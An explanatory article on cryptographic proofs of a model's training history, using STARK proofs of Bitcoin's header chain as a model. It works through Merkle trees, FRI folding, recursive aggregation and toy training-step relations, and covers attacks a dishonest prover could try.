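# Proving a Model's Training History with Succinct Proofs Modelled on Blockchain Header Chains

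## Block headers, training runs and short proofs: the background

A proof of training is a cryptographic proof that a stated training run, with stated data, settings and starting point, produced a given machine-learning model. It would let an outsider check the developer's account of the run without repeating it. The idea has a precedent in the digital currency Bitcoin, where a proof small enough for a phone to check can establish that the whole chain of block headers, the short summaries that link the currency's records together, follows the rules. Whether the same construction can work for training is an open question. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) reports that the largest proof of training so far covers one fine-tuning step of a model with 13 billion parameters. A full run of a large model takes a very long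 series of such steps.

A buyer, auditor or regulator who receives a model today gets a file of numbers and, usually, a document about how the developer produced them. They can learn little from the numbers about how the model was trained. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, give the case of a company that pays a contractor to train a model and wants to know that the contractor used the agreed data and procedure. The company could train the model again and compare the results, but this is seldom practical. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite published cost estimates of 60 to 120 million dollars for one run. Whoever repeats the run also needs the data and code, which the developer may refuse to hand over. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms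 to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider having a verifier re-run only part of the declared work in a data center that both sides trust not to leak secrets, though they call such shared infrastructure "a tall order".

The problem has become practical because several laws now use the amount of computation in a training run as a trigger. Under *Article 51* of the European Union's AI Act (European Commission), a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the elementary additions and multiplications of numerical computing. The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks and supply the supporting information itself, according to *Article 52* (European Commission). Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* describes the first stage as a self-assessment in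 which the provider calculates its own figure. California and New York set the threshold at 10²⁶, according to Rijo's *Explaining frontier model* (2026). California's law lets government bodies verify what companies disclose, an approach that the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) sets out at length. But Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues find that there is not yet any technical means of checking a claim about a training run, so enforcement depends on what developers report.

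IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and some far fewer. That would put most of them under California's threshold. McCandlish proposed lowering the threshold to 10²⁵, and conceded that Anthropic cannot see other developers' numbers, which laboratories usually keep secret for competitive reasons. Outsiders may have good reason to believe his statement about Claude, but they have no way to check it.

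### Hashes, commitments and Merkle trees

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, which Bitcoin uses, produces 256 bits, or 32 bytes. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one comma gives a hash with no visible relation to the old one. Some different files must share a hash, because there are more possible files than possible hashes (Balan and colleagues note that counting alone proves this for inputs of 257 bits). The scheme's security depends on nobody being able to find two such files.

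A hash can therefore serve as a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes data so that its owner cannot change it later. A developer who publishes the hash of a dataset before training cannot afterwards claim that a different dataset was the original. A commitment should be binding, so that the owner cannot open it to a different value, and hiding, so that it reveals nothing about the contents. A bare hash is binding but hides poorly when the contents are easy to guess. Anyone who suspects that the dataset is a particular public copy of Wikipedia can hash that copy and compare the two hashes. Adding a long secret random string to the data before hashing removes this weakness.

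One hash over a whole dataset has a drawback, in that checking a single item against it takes the whole dataset. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, solves this by hashing in pairs. Take four files A, B, C and D, and write H for the hash function:

- Hash each file: a = H(A), b = H(B), c = H(C), d = H(D).
- Join the hashes in pairs and hash again: ab = H(a, b) and cd = H(c, d).
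- Join those two: root = H(ab, cd).

The 32-byte root is a commitment to all four files and their order. To show that D is the fourth file, its owner hands over D and two hashes, c and ab. The verifier computes d from D, then cd from c and d, then the root from ab and cd, and compares the result with the published root. The verifier never sees A, B or C. To pass off a false file as D, the owner would have to find two different inputs with the same hash at some level of the tree. Each doubling of the list adds one hash to the proof, so the membership proof for a list of about a million files (2²⁰) is 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

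### Headers, proof of work and light clients

Bitcoin is a public record of payments that many computers keep jointly, with no central bookkeeper. The computers add payments in batches called blocks, about one every ten minutes. Each block has an 80-byte header. *Block Chain*, a page of Bitcoin's developer documentation, lists the header's six fields: a version number (4 bytes), the hash of the previous block's header (32), the Merkle root of the block's transactions (32), a time (4), a compressed difficulty target (4) and an arbitrary number called the nonce (4).

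Each header contains the hash of the previous header, which links the headers into a chain. If someone alters one payment in an old block, that block's Merkle root changes, which changes its header and the header's hash. The new hash no longer matches the one stored in the next header. Updating the next header to match breaks the link to the one after it, and so on up to the newest. The full blocks are attached to the headers but are not links in the chain themselves, and a lecturer in an MIT OpenCourseWare course suggests that "headerchain" would be a better name.

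Hash links alone would not stop a forger, who could recompute every later header. Proof of work makes this recomputation require far more computation. A header is valid only if its own hash, read as a number, is no larger than the difficulty target. Since nobody can predict a hash, miners (participants who search for new blocks) can find such a header only by trying one nonce after another. There are about 4.3 billion possible nonces, and a miner who runs out of them changes the time or one of the transactions and starts again. Each additional zero bit required at the start of the hash doubles the expected number of attempts, but anybody can check the result by computing one hash.

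Proof of work also settles which chain counts when there are several. Participants follow the one with the most work, so an attacker who wants to replace a past block has to redo the work of that block and all later ones, then overtake the chain that everyone else is extending. In *Bitcoin*, the 2008 paper that introduced the currency, the pseudonymous Nakamoto calculated that an attacker with a tenth of the computing power has about a 0.02 percent chance of undoing a payment once six blocks have followed it. If the attacker has 30 percent, the recipient has to wait for 24 blocks before the chance falls below 0.1 percent. Choosing between chains is separate from checking that a chain obeys the rules, since two competing chains can both be valid.

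A full node is a computer that stores every block and checks every payment. A light client stores only the headers. To find out whether a payment took place, it asks a full node for the Merkle proof that links the payment to a header, as with file D above. This saves storage but gives a weaker guarantee. *zkBridge* (2022) notes that a light client can verify only some of the properties that a full node verifies. It can tell that a block contains the payment, and the work done on later blocks suggests that the network accepted it, but the client has not checked the payment itself. Nakamoto warned that an attacker who overpowers the network can deceive such a client for as long as the attack lasts.

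Block headers take up 4.2 megabytes a year by Nakamoto's calculation, or about 75 megabytes since the first block in January 2009. A phone can easily store that, but the total grows with the chain, and *Efficient Query Verification for Blockchain Superlight Clients Using SNARKs* (2025) points out that staying online to follow every new header also drains the client's battery. The solution in *Applications Of Zero-Knowledge Proofs On Bitcoin* (2025) is to have someone else go through the headers and produce one short proof that they form a valid chain, which the client checks instead of hashing each header. The proofs of interest here are STARKs, which need only hash functions and checks on polynomials.

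### A training run as a chain of updates

Training also proceeds in small steps, each starting from the result of the last. A neural network's behavior depends on its weights, the adjustable numbers that make up most of its parameters. At each step, the training program takes a batch, a small group of examples from the dataset, and computes the loss, a measure of how badly the network does on that batch. The program then computes the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Finally, an optimizer, the rule for turning gradients into new weights, moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The settings the developer chooses, such as the batch size and the learning rate (how far the weights move at each step), are called hyperparameters.

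In the simplest optimizer the new weight is w′ = w − ηg, where g is the gradient and η the learning rate. Most optimizers in use also remember something of past gradients. One common form, momentum, keeps a running total m for every weight:

m′ = βm + g

w′ = w − ηm′

With w = 1, g = 2, η = 0.1 and β = 0.9, a step that starts with m = 0 gives m′ = 2 and a new weight of 0.8. If earlier steps have left m at 5, the same step gives m′ = 6.5 and a new weight of 0.35. The weights, batch and settings are the same in both cases, so a record of the weights alone does not determine the next weights.

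The same goes for randomness. Training programs shuffle the data, and some switch off random parts of the network at each step. They draw these choices from a generator that produces a fixed sequence of numbers from a starting value, the random seed, and the program's place in that sequence affects the next step. So does its place in the dataset, and so does the step number if the learning rate follows a schedule. All of this together is the training state: the weights, the optimizer memory, the random-number state and the position in the data. With S for the state, B for the batch and F for the whole update procedure under fixed hyperparameters, a run consists of repetitions of

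S′ = F(S, B)

from the initial state to the last one, which contains the finished model's weights. F is the transition rule of the run.

Developers save copies of the training state, called checkpoints, so that they can resume after a crash. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the weights of a 405-billion-parameter model at about 810 gigabytes, at two bytes per weight and not counting optimizer memory. Saving the weights at a hundred consecutive steps would take 81 terabytes, which they consider modest for a large computing cluster. Saving every step of a long run would need vastly more storage, so the usual alternative is to keep occasional checkpoints and enough information to recompute the steps between them.

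Set next to each other, the two histories have the same outline:

| | Bitcoin's header chain | Training run |
|---|---|---|
| State | Hash of the latest header, current difficulty target, recent block times | Weights, optimizer memory, random-number state, position in the data |
| Input | The next 80-byte header | The next batch |
| Rule | The new header holds the previous header's hash, meets the target and has an allowed time | Compute the gradient on the batch and update the state under the fixed hyperparameters |
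| Output | The state after the new header | The state after the update |

Bitcoin's rule accepts or rejects a header that a miner has already found, whereas the training rule computes a new state. This difference matters less for a proof than it might seem, because in both cases a checker can take an old state, an input and a proposed new state, and check whether the rule allows that step. If every step passes and each begins where the previous one ended, the whole history follows the rule.

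### What a short proof has to guarantee

Checking each step in that way would still take as much work as the run itself. In a proof system, the prover, here the developer, carries out the computation and produces a proof, and the verifier checks only the proof. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) uses the term computational integrity for the verifier's assurance that an output came from running a particular program on a particular input. The prover may also use a hidden input, which is data used to make the proof but never shown to the verifier. For a training run, this could be the batches and all the states between the first and the last.

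Completeness means that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true statement. Soundness, which protects the verifier, means that a false statement passes only with negligible, or stated, probability. A designer might set that probability at 2⁻¹⁰⁰, roughly one in 10³⁰. In practical systems, soundness usually holds against provers with limited computing power, who cannot, for instance, break the hash function. Cryptographers call such a system an argument instead of a proof. STARKs are arguments (the A stands for "argument"), although almost everyone calls their output a proof.

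Succinctness means that the proof is much shorter, and much faster to check, than the computation it is about. A proof of provenance must be succinct because otherwise the auditor might as well repeat the run. It must also be sound, or a developer could prove a training history that breaks the stated rules.

Zero knowledge is a separate property from succinctness, and means that the verifier learns nothing from a proof except that the statement is true. People often confuse the two, and Allen and colleagues complain that people who work on blockchains say "ZK" for proofs that are merely succinct. Bitcoin's headers are public, so a proof about them doesn't need to be zero knowledge. Neither does a proof about a model whose weights and training data are public. Such a proof is still useful because, as Balan and colleagues point out about proofs without zero knowledge in general, it saves others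 from repeating a large computation.

A company that wants to keep its weights or dataset secret needs a zero-knowledge proof. A succinct proof is too short to contain the dataset, but it can still reveal small parts of the computation unless it is also zero-knowledge. The company would publish commitments to the dataset and weights, then prove statements about the committed values. If the proof is also non-interactive, meaning that the prover needs no messages from the verifier, every customer and regulator can check the same copy, even years after the training run.

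## How a STARK proof of Bitcoin's header chain is made and checked

The statement to prove is that a list of headers, running from Bitcoin's first block to a recent one, follows the rules for headers. Rarimo Protocol's *Wrapless book* (2025), the design of a lending system for bitcoins, writes it as a relation between public and hidden inputs. The public inputs are the first header, h₀, and the last, hₙ. The headers in between are hidden inputs, although anyone can download them. With H for SHA-256 applied twice, the prover must have headers such that, for every i from 1 to n:

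- hᵢ contains H(hᵢ₋₁), the hash of the header before it.
- H(hᵢ), read as a number, is no larger than the target Tᵢ.
- The time in hᵢ is later than the median of the times in the 11 headers before it.

Rarimo's formula has one target for all headers. A proof of the whole history needs a further condition, because Bitcoin adjusts the target every 2,016 blocks, and a prover who could pick the targets would pick easy ones. The rule is

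T′ = T × t / (two weeks)

where t is the time that the last period took, and the factor t / (two weeks) may not go below 1/4 or above 4. If miners finish a period in ten days, the target shrinks to 10/14 of its old value and each new block takes 1.4 times as many attempts. The rule contains an old slip, in that t spans only 2,015 gaps between blocks while two weeks is the time allowed for 2,016. A proof has to copy the slip, or it would reject the real chain.

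One rule cannot go into the proof because it depends on when a header arrives. Bitcoin's nodes reject a header whose timestamp is more than two hours ahead of their own clocks, so the client has to compare the last header's timestamp with its own clock.

A program needs only about 150 bytes of state to check the next header, however long the chain has become. The *Raito SPV Verify SDK*, a toolkit from the proof-system company StarkWare for checking header proofs, lists the whole state: the height (the number of the latest block), the total work so far, the latest hash, the current target, the start time of the current 2,016-block period and the recent block times.

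### Turning a computation into polynomials

A STARK begins with an execution table, which has one row for each step of the computation and one column for each value the program keeps. When the computation checks Bitcoin's headers, most rows hold rounds of SHA-256. That table is too large to follow by hand, but the method is the same for a tiny program that squares a number three times.

All arithmetic in the example is modulo 17, so only the remainder after division by 17 counts. Starting from 3, the squares are 9, then 81, which leaves 13, then 169, which leaves 16. The prover claims that three squarings take 3 to 16. Each row also gets a label, and the labels are powers of 4, so that multiplying a label by 4 leads to the next row:

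| Label x | 1 | 4 | 16 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 3 | 9 | 13 | 16 |

Exactly one polynomial of degree 3 or less passes through these four points:

P(x) = 6 + 13x + 2x² + 16x³

The squaring rule now becomes an equation, P(4x) = P(x)², which must hold at the labels 1, 4 and 16. (It need not hold at 13, the last row.) In other words, P(4x) − P(x)² must be zero at those three labels. A polynomial that is zero at a point a is divisible by x − a, so the following division comes out without a remainder:

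Q(x) = (P(4x) − P(x)²) / ((x − 1)(x − 4)(x − 16)) = 1 + 4x + 16x³

If any squaring in the table were wrong, the division would leave a remainder and no polynomial Q would fit. The same test applies to the first and last values. P(x) − 3 must be divisible by x − 1, and P(x) − 16 by x − 13. Checking the computation now means checking that these quotients are polynomials of low degree.

### Checking a few random points

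The prover next evaluates P and Q at points outside the original table, for instance 3, 5, 6, 7, 10, 11, 12 and 14. It puts the results in a Merkle tree and sends the root to the verifier, after which it cannot change the entries. The verifier picks a random point, say x = 3, and the prover reveals P(3) = 2, P(12) = 14 and Q(3) = 3, each with its Merkle proof. The verifier computes the numerator, 14 − 2² = 10, and the denominator, (3 − 1)(3 − 4)(3 − 16) = 26, which is 9 modulo 17. The check passes at this point because the denominator times Q(3) is 9 × 3 = 27, which is 10 modulo 17 and equals the numerator.

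A few such checks are very likely to catch an error because two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. *A Comparative Analysis of zk-SNARKs and zk-STARKs* (2025) uses a program that computes 1,023 values of a sequence built from squares, and extends the table to 8,192 points. If the rule fails anywhere in the table, the two sides of the equation are different polynomials of degree below 2,048, so they agree at less than a quarter of the points. One random query therefore misses the error with probability below 1/4, and twenty all miss it with probability below one in a trillion.

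This assumes that the committed entries come from low-degree polynomials. A dishonest prover could instead start from a false table, fill in the Q column by dividing at each point separately, and pass every query. The verifier therefore also needs a low-degree test, and STARKs use FRI (Fast Reed–Solomon Interactive Oracle Proof of Proximity).

FRI works by folding a polynomial in half. Q has an even part, 1, and an odd part, x(4 + 16x²). Write y for x². The verifier sends a random number, say 5, and the prover combines the two parts into a new polynomial in y:

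1 + 5 × (4 + 16y) = 21 + 80y, which leaves 4 + 12y

The degree has fallen from 3 to 1, and the number of points has halved because pairs such as 3 and −3 (which is 14 modulo 17) have the same square. The prover commits to the new values, and the verifier can check the fold at any point from two old values. For example, Q(3) = 3 and Q(14) = 16, so modulo 17 the even part is (3 + 16)/2 = 1 and the odd part divided by x is (3 − 16)/(2 × 3) = 12. The fold then gives 1 + 5 × 12 = 61, which is 10 modulo 17. This matches the new polynomial at y = 9, which gives 4 + 12 × 9 = 112, also 10 modulo 17. If the next random number is 2, the second fold gives 4 + 2 × 12 = 28, which is 11 modulo 17. The polynomial is now a constant, and the verifier can easily check that its value is the same at every remaining point.

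In *Topos* (2022), a protocol for connecting blockchains, the prover also folds until the polynomial is constant or simple enough to check directly. If the original entries were far from any low-degree polynomial, honest folding will almost never produce a constant last layer. The prover would have to falsify a fold to get one, and random queries would detect this. To avoid testing every column and rule separately, the prover first multiplies each polynomial by a random coefficient, adds the results and tests the sum.

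A table of a thousand rows needs about ten folds and one of a million rows needs about twenty, so checking takes little computation even for large tables. *Proposal* (2025), a request to add a STARK-checking instruction to Bitcoin, states that checking time grows with the logarithm of the computation's size and is tens of milliseconds on standard hardware.

The prover must commit to the tables before learning the query points, because otherwise it could make the tables correct only at those points. The prover cannot exchange messages with each of the thousands of phones that check the proof, so it uses the Fiat–Shamir transformation, which derives the random numbers, or challenges, from a hash of everything committed so far. *Every Bit Counts in Consensus* (2023) describes a simple form that uses the Merkle root as the seed for the queries. If the prover alters one entry, the root changes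 and so do the query points. As *FASTAR* (2026) points out, a STARK therefore uses hash functions to produce both the commitments and the challenges.

A dishonest prover can still alter an entry, see which queries come up, and repeat until the queries miss the error, so a soundness bound has to allow for many attempts. *Isabelle/STARK* (Marmsoler, 2026) proves such a bound in the proof assistant Isabelle for a repeated-squaring program like the one above, with 1,024 values, 192-bit numbers and 640 queries. A prover who makes at most 2²⁰ hash calls, about a million, gets a wrong final value accepted with probability at most 2⁻¹³⁷. The theorem assumes an ideal random hash function and does not cover secrecy or any software in use. A demonstration page for StarkWare's header proof, *Don't trust,verify*, lists 96 bits of security, which means that a forger should expect to need roughly 2⁹⁶ attempts.

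### Joining many proofs into one

Hashing a header takes three runs of SHA-256's inner function, two for the first hash and one for the second. Each run has 64 rounds, so 900,000 headers take about 170 million rounds. *Applications Of Zero-Knowledge Proofs On Bitcoin* identifies SHA-256 as the main source of work in proving a header, because the function operates on individual bits while the proof system works with large numbers. One table for the whole chain would need an enormous amount of memory, so provers divide the chain into batches.

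Recursion puts the batches back together. Checking a proof is itself a computation, and a short one. The prover can run the checking program on an existing proof, record that run in an execution table, and prove the new table like any other. The result is a proof that the old proof passed. The software of ZeroSync, a Swiss non-profit that made the first STARK proof of Bitcoin's headers, does this with three operations. In the example commands that Linus, George and colleagues (2023), in *header_chain*, give for it, they work as follows:

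- A batch proof covers 63 headers, numbers 0 to 62.
- Aggregation takes that proof and the proof of headers 63 to 125, and makes one proof of headers 0 to 125.
- An increment takes the proof of headers 0 to 62 and the next 63 headers themselves, and makes one proof of them all.

The program that joins two proofs must check that each is valid and that the state at the end of the first equals the state at the start of the second. Otherwise, the prover could join pieces of different chains. The joining program must also check which program each proof is about, or a forger could write a program that accepts any header and produce a valid proof that it accepted the forged ones. StarkWare's toolkit specifies the permitted programs by their hashes.

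Extending a proof repeatedly is simple, but each extension has to wait for the one before. Aggregation lets many machines work on different batches at once, then joins the results in pairs until one proof remains. *Guppy* (Danezis, Maram and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference on a light-client system for faster blockchains. With proofs made one after another, the system could handle about 290 changes to the chain's data per second. It handled 2,250 when 14 machines made proofs in parallel and only one small proof per block, which took 0.63 seconds, had to wait for its predecessor.

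Recursion adds proving work, because each join must prove a run of the checking program. StarkWare's *Minutes to Seconds* reports that this used to take about a minute per proof, and that rebuilding the checking program as a fixed circuit cut the time to three seconds on hardware no more powerful than a common laptop.

A client usually wants to know about one payment, and a proof about headers in general does not mention it. The header program therefore also builds a Merkle tree whose items are the headers, and its root is part of the proof's public output. Given a recent proof, the client takes these steps:

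- It checks the proof, and reads off the latest state and the root of the header tree.
- It checks a Merkle proof that a particular header is in that tree. For 900,000 headers this is about 20 hashes.
- It checks a second Merkle proof that the payment is in that header's block. For a block of 4,000 payments this is 12 hashes.

Together the two Merkle proofs take up about a kilobyte.

### What the proof costs and what it saves

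According to *Introducing STARK proofs to Bitcoin*, a set of slides by Linus, a founder of ZeroSync, the project's header proof took 14 machines eight days to make and cost $4,000. Each machine had 500 gigabytes of memory. The proof was 200 kilobytes, and an iPhone could check it in five seconds. Linus expected improvements of a hundred to a thousand times from using smaller numbers, special support for SHA-256 and better hardware.

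StarkWare proved Bitcoin's entire header chain in September 2025 with a program called Raito. The proof took 6.5 hours and cost $13.50, about a three-hundredth of ZeroSync's cost, according to the announcement reproduced in Aligned Layer's *ZK Industry News* (2025). Abdel (2025), who made the announcement for StarkWare, explained that one machine generates the proof once for everybody and that checking it takes 50 to 100 milliseconds, even on a phone. The explanation was a response to some readers' belief that a user must wait 6.5 hours. The demonstration page lists a proof size of 1.2 megabytes and a checking time of under a second.

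StarkWare's *Raito*, the project's repository, describes a program built on the increment operation. The program takes a batch of blocks and a proof of the state before them, and outputs a proof of the state after them. Abdel gives 10,000 headers as an example of a batch, so 900,000 headers would make 90 batches. StarkWare still labels the software as early and unfit for production. A user must also trust that the program, the compiler for its language (Cairo), the prover and the mathematics of STARKs contain no errors, though people need to review these only when they change, not for every new block.

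The proof saves less than the technique might suggest, and a client with a normal connection could manage without such a proof. At 80 bytes each, 900,000 headers come to 72 megabytes, which is sixty times the size of the proof but only about as much as a phone downloads during a short video. An ordinary processor can hash all the headers in about a second. Succinct's *BTC Warp*, an earlier project with a different proof system, had a smaller proof of less than 30 kilobytes.

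A proof of the header chain is worthwhile when checking the headers is expensive or when many people would otherwise repeat the work. Rarimo's team wrote a program that tracks Bitcoin's headers on the Ethereum blockchain, where users pay for each operation. In June 2025 they estimated that feeding it the whole chain would cost about $775,300. They proposed to replace the first 890,000 headers with a single proof and check only the last 10,000 one by one.

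### What a header proof leaves unchecked

The header rules do not cover whether a block's payments are valid. A miner could include a payment that spends coins that never existed, compute the Merkle root over all the block's payments, and find a nonce. The resulting header would still link to its predecessor, meet its target and have a permitted time. A STARK proof that includes this header would be sound, and a client could use it to "confirm" the false payment.

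A miner who puts invalid payments in a block with a valid header loses money. Full nodes check the payments, reject the block and build on another one, so the miner has paid for electricity and gets neither the block reward (3.125 bitcoins since April 2024) nor the fees. A client that checks only headers relies on most miners finding this unattractive. Bünz, Kiffer and colleagues (2020), who proposed that light clients examine only a random sample of headers, point out this weakness in ordinary light clients, and a STARK proof of the headers has it too. ZeroSync's demonstration carried a notice that it "verifies no transactions yet", as quoted in No BS Bitcoin's *ZeroSync's Header Chain Verifier*.

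The proof also doesn't establish which valid chain is Bitcoin's. A forger can start from Bitcoin's real first block and give the headers timestamps 601 seconds apart, which is just enough to keep the difficulty at its minimum. A header at that difficulty takes about 2³² hashes, so 900,000 of them take about 4 × 10¹⁵. One mining machine running at 100 trillion hashes a second would finish in 40 seconds. All the headers would be valid, and proving them would take no more computation than proving the real ones.

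A client that receives both proofs can immediately detect the forgery by comparing the total work, which each proof carries as part of the state. The real chain took more than 10²⁸ hashes, over ten trillion times as many as the forged one. But a client that receives only the forger's proof has nothing to compare it with, and no proof can rule out the existence of a heavier chain. Linus lists this as a limitation and concludes that the client needs at least one honest peer. StarkWare leaves the choice of chain outside Raito's scope. Its toolkit lets the client require a minimum amount of work, but the default is about 1.8 × 10²⁴ hashes, only a few blocks' worth at 2025 difficulty.

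### Proving whole blocks

A proof that doesn't rely on miners for the validity of payments has to cover every Bitcoin rule, including the check of every signature. When Linus (2023) announced work towards such a proof in *ZeroSync*, the Bitcoin developer Peter Todd objected that it meant writing Bitcoin's rules a second time. Bitcoin has no official specification apart from the behavior of its main program, Bitcoin Core, and Todd pointed to a long history of rewritten versions that differed from it in some detail. A proof made with a faulty copy would show that payments follow the copy's rules rather than Bitcoin's. Such a fault was plausible, since ZeroSync warned users that its own code was still full of critical security bugs.

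A participant in the same discussion suggested avoiding the problem by proving a run of Bitcoin Core itself. This requires a zkVM, a proof system whose execution table records the instructions of a general-purpose processor, so that it can prove a run of any program compiled for that processor. In August 2026, a system called Hazync was doing this. *Running Core's real consensus code inside a zkVM*, by Hazync's pseudonymous developer, Defenwcyke, describes compiling Bitcoin Core's rule-checking code with only small adjustments and running it in a zkVM made by RISC Zero.

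For each block, the program checks the header, all signatures and the amounts, and checks that no coin is spent twice. The last check needs a list of all unspent coins, which takes up many gigabytes and is too large to carry from proof to proof. Hazync keeps only a few hashes, the roots of Merkle trees that contain the coins. Whoever supplies the block also supplies a Merkle proof for each coin it spends. The program checks these proofs, removes the spent coins, adds the new ones and outputs new roots for the next block.

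The system then folds the block proofs together in a tree, checking at each join that the latest hash, the roots and the total work match. Defenwcyke reports that it at first allowed any two neighboring proofs to fold, which led to 581 folds for 96 blocks when 95 would have been enough. All 581 proofs were valid, but most were unnecessary. The system now folds only pairs of equal width. It builds one proof from Bitcoin's first block onwards, because a proof of a block in the middle holds only if the state before it was genuine. When Defenwcyke wrote, that proof had reached block 7,819 and took 27 milliseconds to check.

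Proving block 741,000, in which 670 coins were spent, took 55 minutes on two L40S graphics processors, including 27 minutes to join the block's 16 parts. Defenwcyke estimates about 17 GPU-years for the whole chain, but the same author's other figures suggest this is too low. Defenwcyke puts two weeks of recent blocks at 378 to 630 GPU-days, assuming 2.7 seconds per spent coin and 6,000 to 10,000 coins spent in a typical recent block. At that rate, 17 GPU-years would cover only four to eight months of blocks. Even 17 GPU-years is about 150,000 GPU-hours, compared with 6.5 hours on one machine for the headers.

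Part of the gap arises because signatures take far more computation than header hashes and there are billions of them. The zkVM is also slower because it is general-purpose. *Benchmarking SLH-DSA STARK Aggregation*, a message to Bitcoin's developers, cites a test in which StarkWare's specialized prover ran chains of SHA-256 up to 85 times faster than RISC Zero's on an ordinary processor. Defenwcyke gave up that speed to follow Bitcoin's rules faithfully. So far nobody else has audited the system thoroughly or rebuilt its program to confirm which code the proofs are about.

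### Why the construction works for headers

Header proofs came to take little computation within a few years because the header chain suits the method unusually well. Its state is so small that two proofs can be joined if about 150 bytes match, and no proof has to handle more of the past than that. Hazync shows that hashes can stand in for a larger state, but this works only because each block touches a few thousand coins out of a very long list. A training step changes every weight, so a proof of the step has to deal with all of them.

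The arithmetic is also exact. SHA-256 and integer comparison give the same bits on every machine, so a prover who repeats the computation always gets the table that the rules require. Training, by contrast, uses rounded numbers, and two machines may round differently.

Bitcoin's rule for checking headers is also fixed and public, so a client can hold the hash of the header-checking program and use it for every proof it receives. Each change to the program during Hazync's development gives it a new hash and makes all earlier proofs useless. In early August 2026, this forced Defenwcyke to start again from the first block four times in three days. Proofs of model training could face the same problem, because developers of large models may change their training code in the middle of a run.

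Bitcoin's headers are also public, so anyone can produce the proof or extend someone else's, as Linus points out, and a client can check the result by downloading the headers and hashing them. For a company's model, usually only the company has the data and the intermediate states, so only the company can produce the proof.

Finally, anyone can compare two Bitcoin chains by their total work, so the forger's 40-second chain loses to the real one even though it passes every check. Training histories have no such ranking. A developer could train one model on licensed data and another on stolen data, and have a valid proof for the first. The proof would not show which model customers were using.

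## Stating the claim about a training run and committing to its parts

A proof of training needs a statement as exact as the one for Bitcoin's headers, which specifies a first header, a last header and a rule that links each header to the one before. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) gives a compact statement for a method that trains decision trees. The public inputs are a commitment to the model M and a commitment to the dataset D. The hidden inputs are M, D and the random strings that hide them inside the commitments. The statement is that M = Train(D). An accepted proof shows that the developer has a model and a dataset matching the two commitments, and that the training algorithm turns that dataset into that model.

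A neural network trains in many steps, so the statement has to cover every step and the condition that each step starts from the result of the one before. A model with one weight is enough to show how.

### A run of two steps

Take the model y = wx, which predicts y by multiplying x by a weight w. It starts at w = 0 and trains on the example (1, 2), then on (2, 3), with a step size of 0.1. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient is (wx − y)x and the transition rule is

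w′ = w − 0.1(wx − y)x

On the first example the gradient is (0 − 2) × 1 = −2, so w becomes 0.2. On the second it is (0.4 − 3) × 2 = −5.2, so w becomes 0.72. In the reverse order, w becomes 0.6 and then 0.74, so the same data and settings produce a different model when the order changes.

Proof systems work with whole numbers, so the prover counts in hundredths and writes W = 100w. Multiplying the rule by 1,000 gives

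10W′ = 10W − x(xW − 100y)

and the two steps become two equations that anyone can check:

- 10 × 20 = 10 × 0 − 1 × (1 × 0 − 100 × 2), where both sides are 200.
- 10 × 72 = 10 × 20 − 2 × (2 × 20 − 100 × 3), where both sides are 720.

These steps happen to need no rounding. A third step, on (1, 2) again, would require 10W′ = 848, which has no whole-number solution. The rule then needs a remainder r between 0 and 9, so that 10W′ + r = 848, which gives W′ = 84 and r = 8. The proof must check the range of r, because otherwise W′ = 50 and r = 348 would also pass.

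The weights need range checks too, because the proof system's arithmetic is modulo a prime. For instance, W′ = 4 satisfies 10W′ = 848 modulo 101, since 848 − 40 = 8 × 101. Melissaris and colleagues warn that a dishonest prover can deliberately cause such overflows to make a false model look correctly trained. Their system checks ranges throughout the record of the run.

### The relation in full

For a run of T steps, write S₀ to S_T for the states, B₁ to B_T for the batches and F for the transition rule. The public inputs are T and four commitments: to the starting weights, the data, the settings and the final weights. The states and batches are hidden inputs. The prover must have states and batches such that:

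- S₀ contains the committed starting weights, and its other parts have the initial values that the settings prescribe.
- Each batch Bₜ is the one that the settings and the state Sₜ₋₁ select from the committed data.
- Each state follows from the last, so Sₜ = F(Sₜ₋₁, Bₜ) under the committed settings.
- S_T contains the committed final weights.

In the toy run, the four commitments are to the starting weight 0, the list (1, 2), (2, 3), the rule with its step size of 0.1, and the final weight 0.72. The intermediate weight, 0.2, stays hidden.

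Published designs combine these parts differently. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues hash the training specification, the data root and the root of the starting weights together into one value, which the developer publishes before the run. *OVIG* (2026), a scheme in which a committee checks a training provider's work, also fixes the number of steps and the information needed to repeat them. Its data and starting model are public, so the committee can work out every batch before training begins.

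Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues keep the specification secret to protect the developer's model design, so the auditor learns that the run followed one fixed specification but not which one. To claim a particular learning rate, the developer would have to reveal that setting or prove a separate statement about it.

### What goes wrong when part of the state is missing

The toy optimizer has no memory. With momentum, it would keep a running total m′ = 0.9m + g and update the weight to w′ = w − 0.1m′. The first step gives m = −2 and, as before, w = 0.2. In the second, m becomes 0.9 × (−2) − 5.2 = −7, and w becomes 0.9.

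Suppose the developer proves the two steps separately and commits only to the weight between them. The second proof must start from w = 0.2, but it can start from any m. A dishonest developer can start it with m = 8, which gives m′ = 7.2 − 5.2 = 2 and a final weight of 0. Both proofs are valid and the weights match at the join, although no honest run could have ended with a weight of 0. The developer can reach any other final weight by changing m. A large network has one such total for every weight, so the developer could choose all the weights this way.

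*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) addresses this problem in a system that records training for outsiders to check. Each step's record contains short fingerprints of the weights and the optimizer memory before and after the update, and the fingerprints taken after one update must match those taken before the next. The paper shows that a trainer who wants to insert an invalid update has to cheat on the optimizer memory, the fingerprint of the weights, or both, and it bounds the chance of success in each case.

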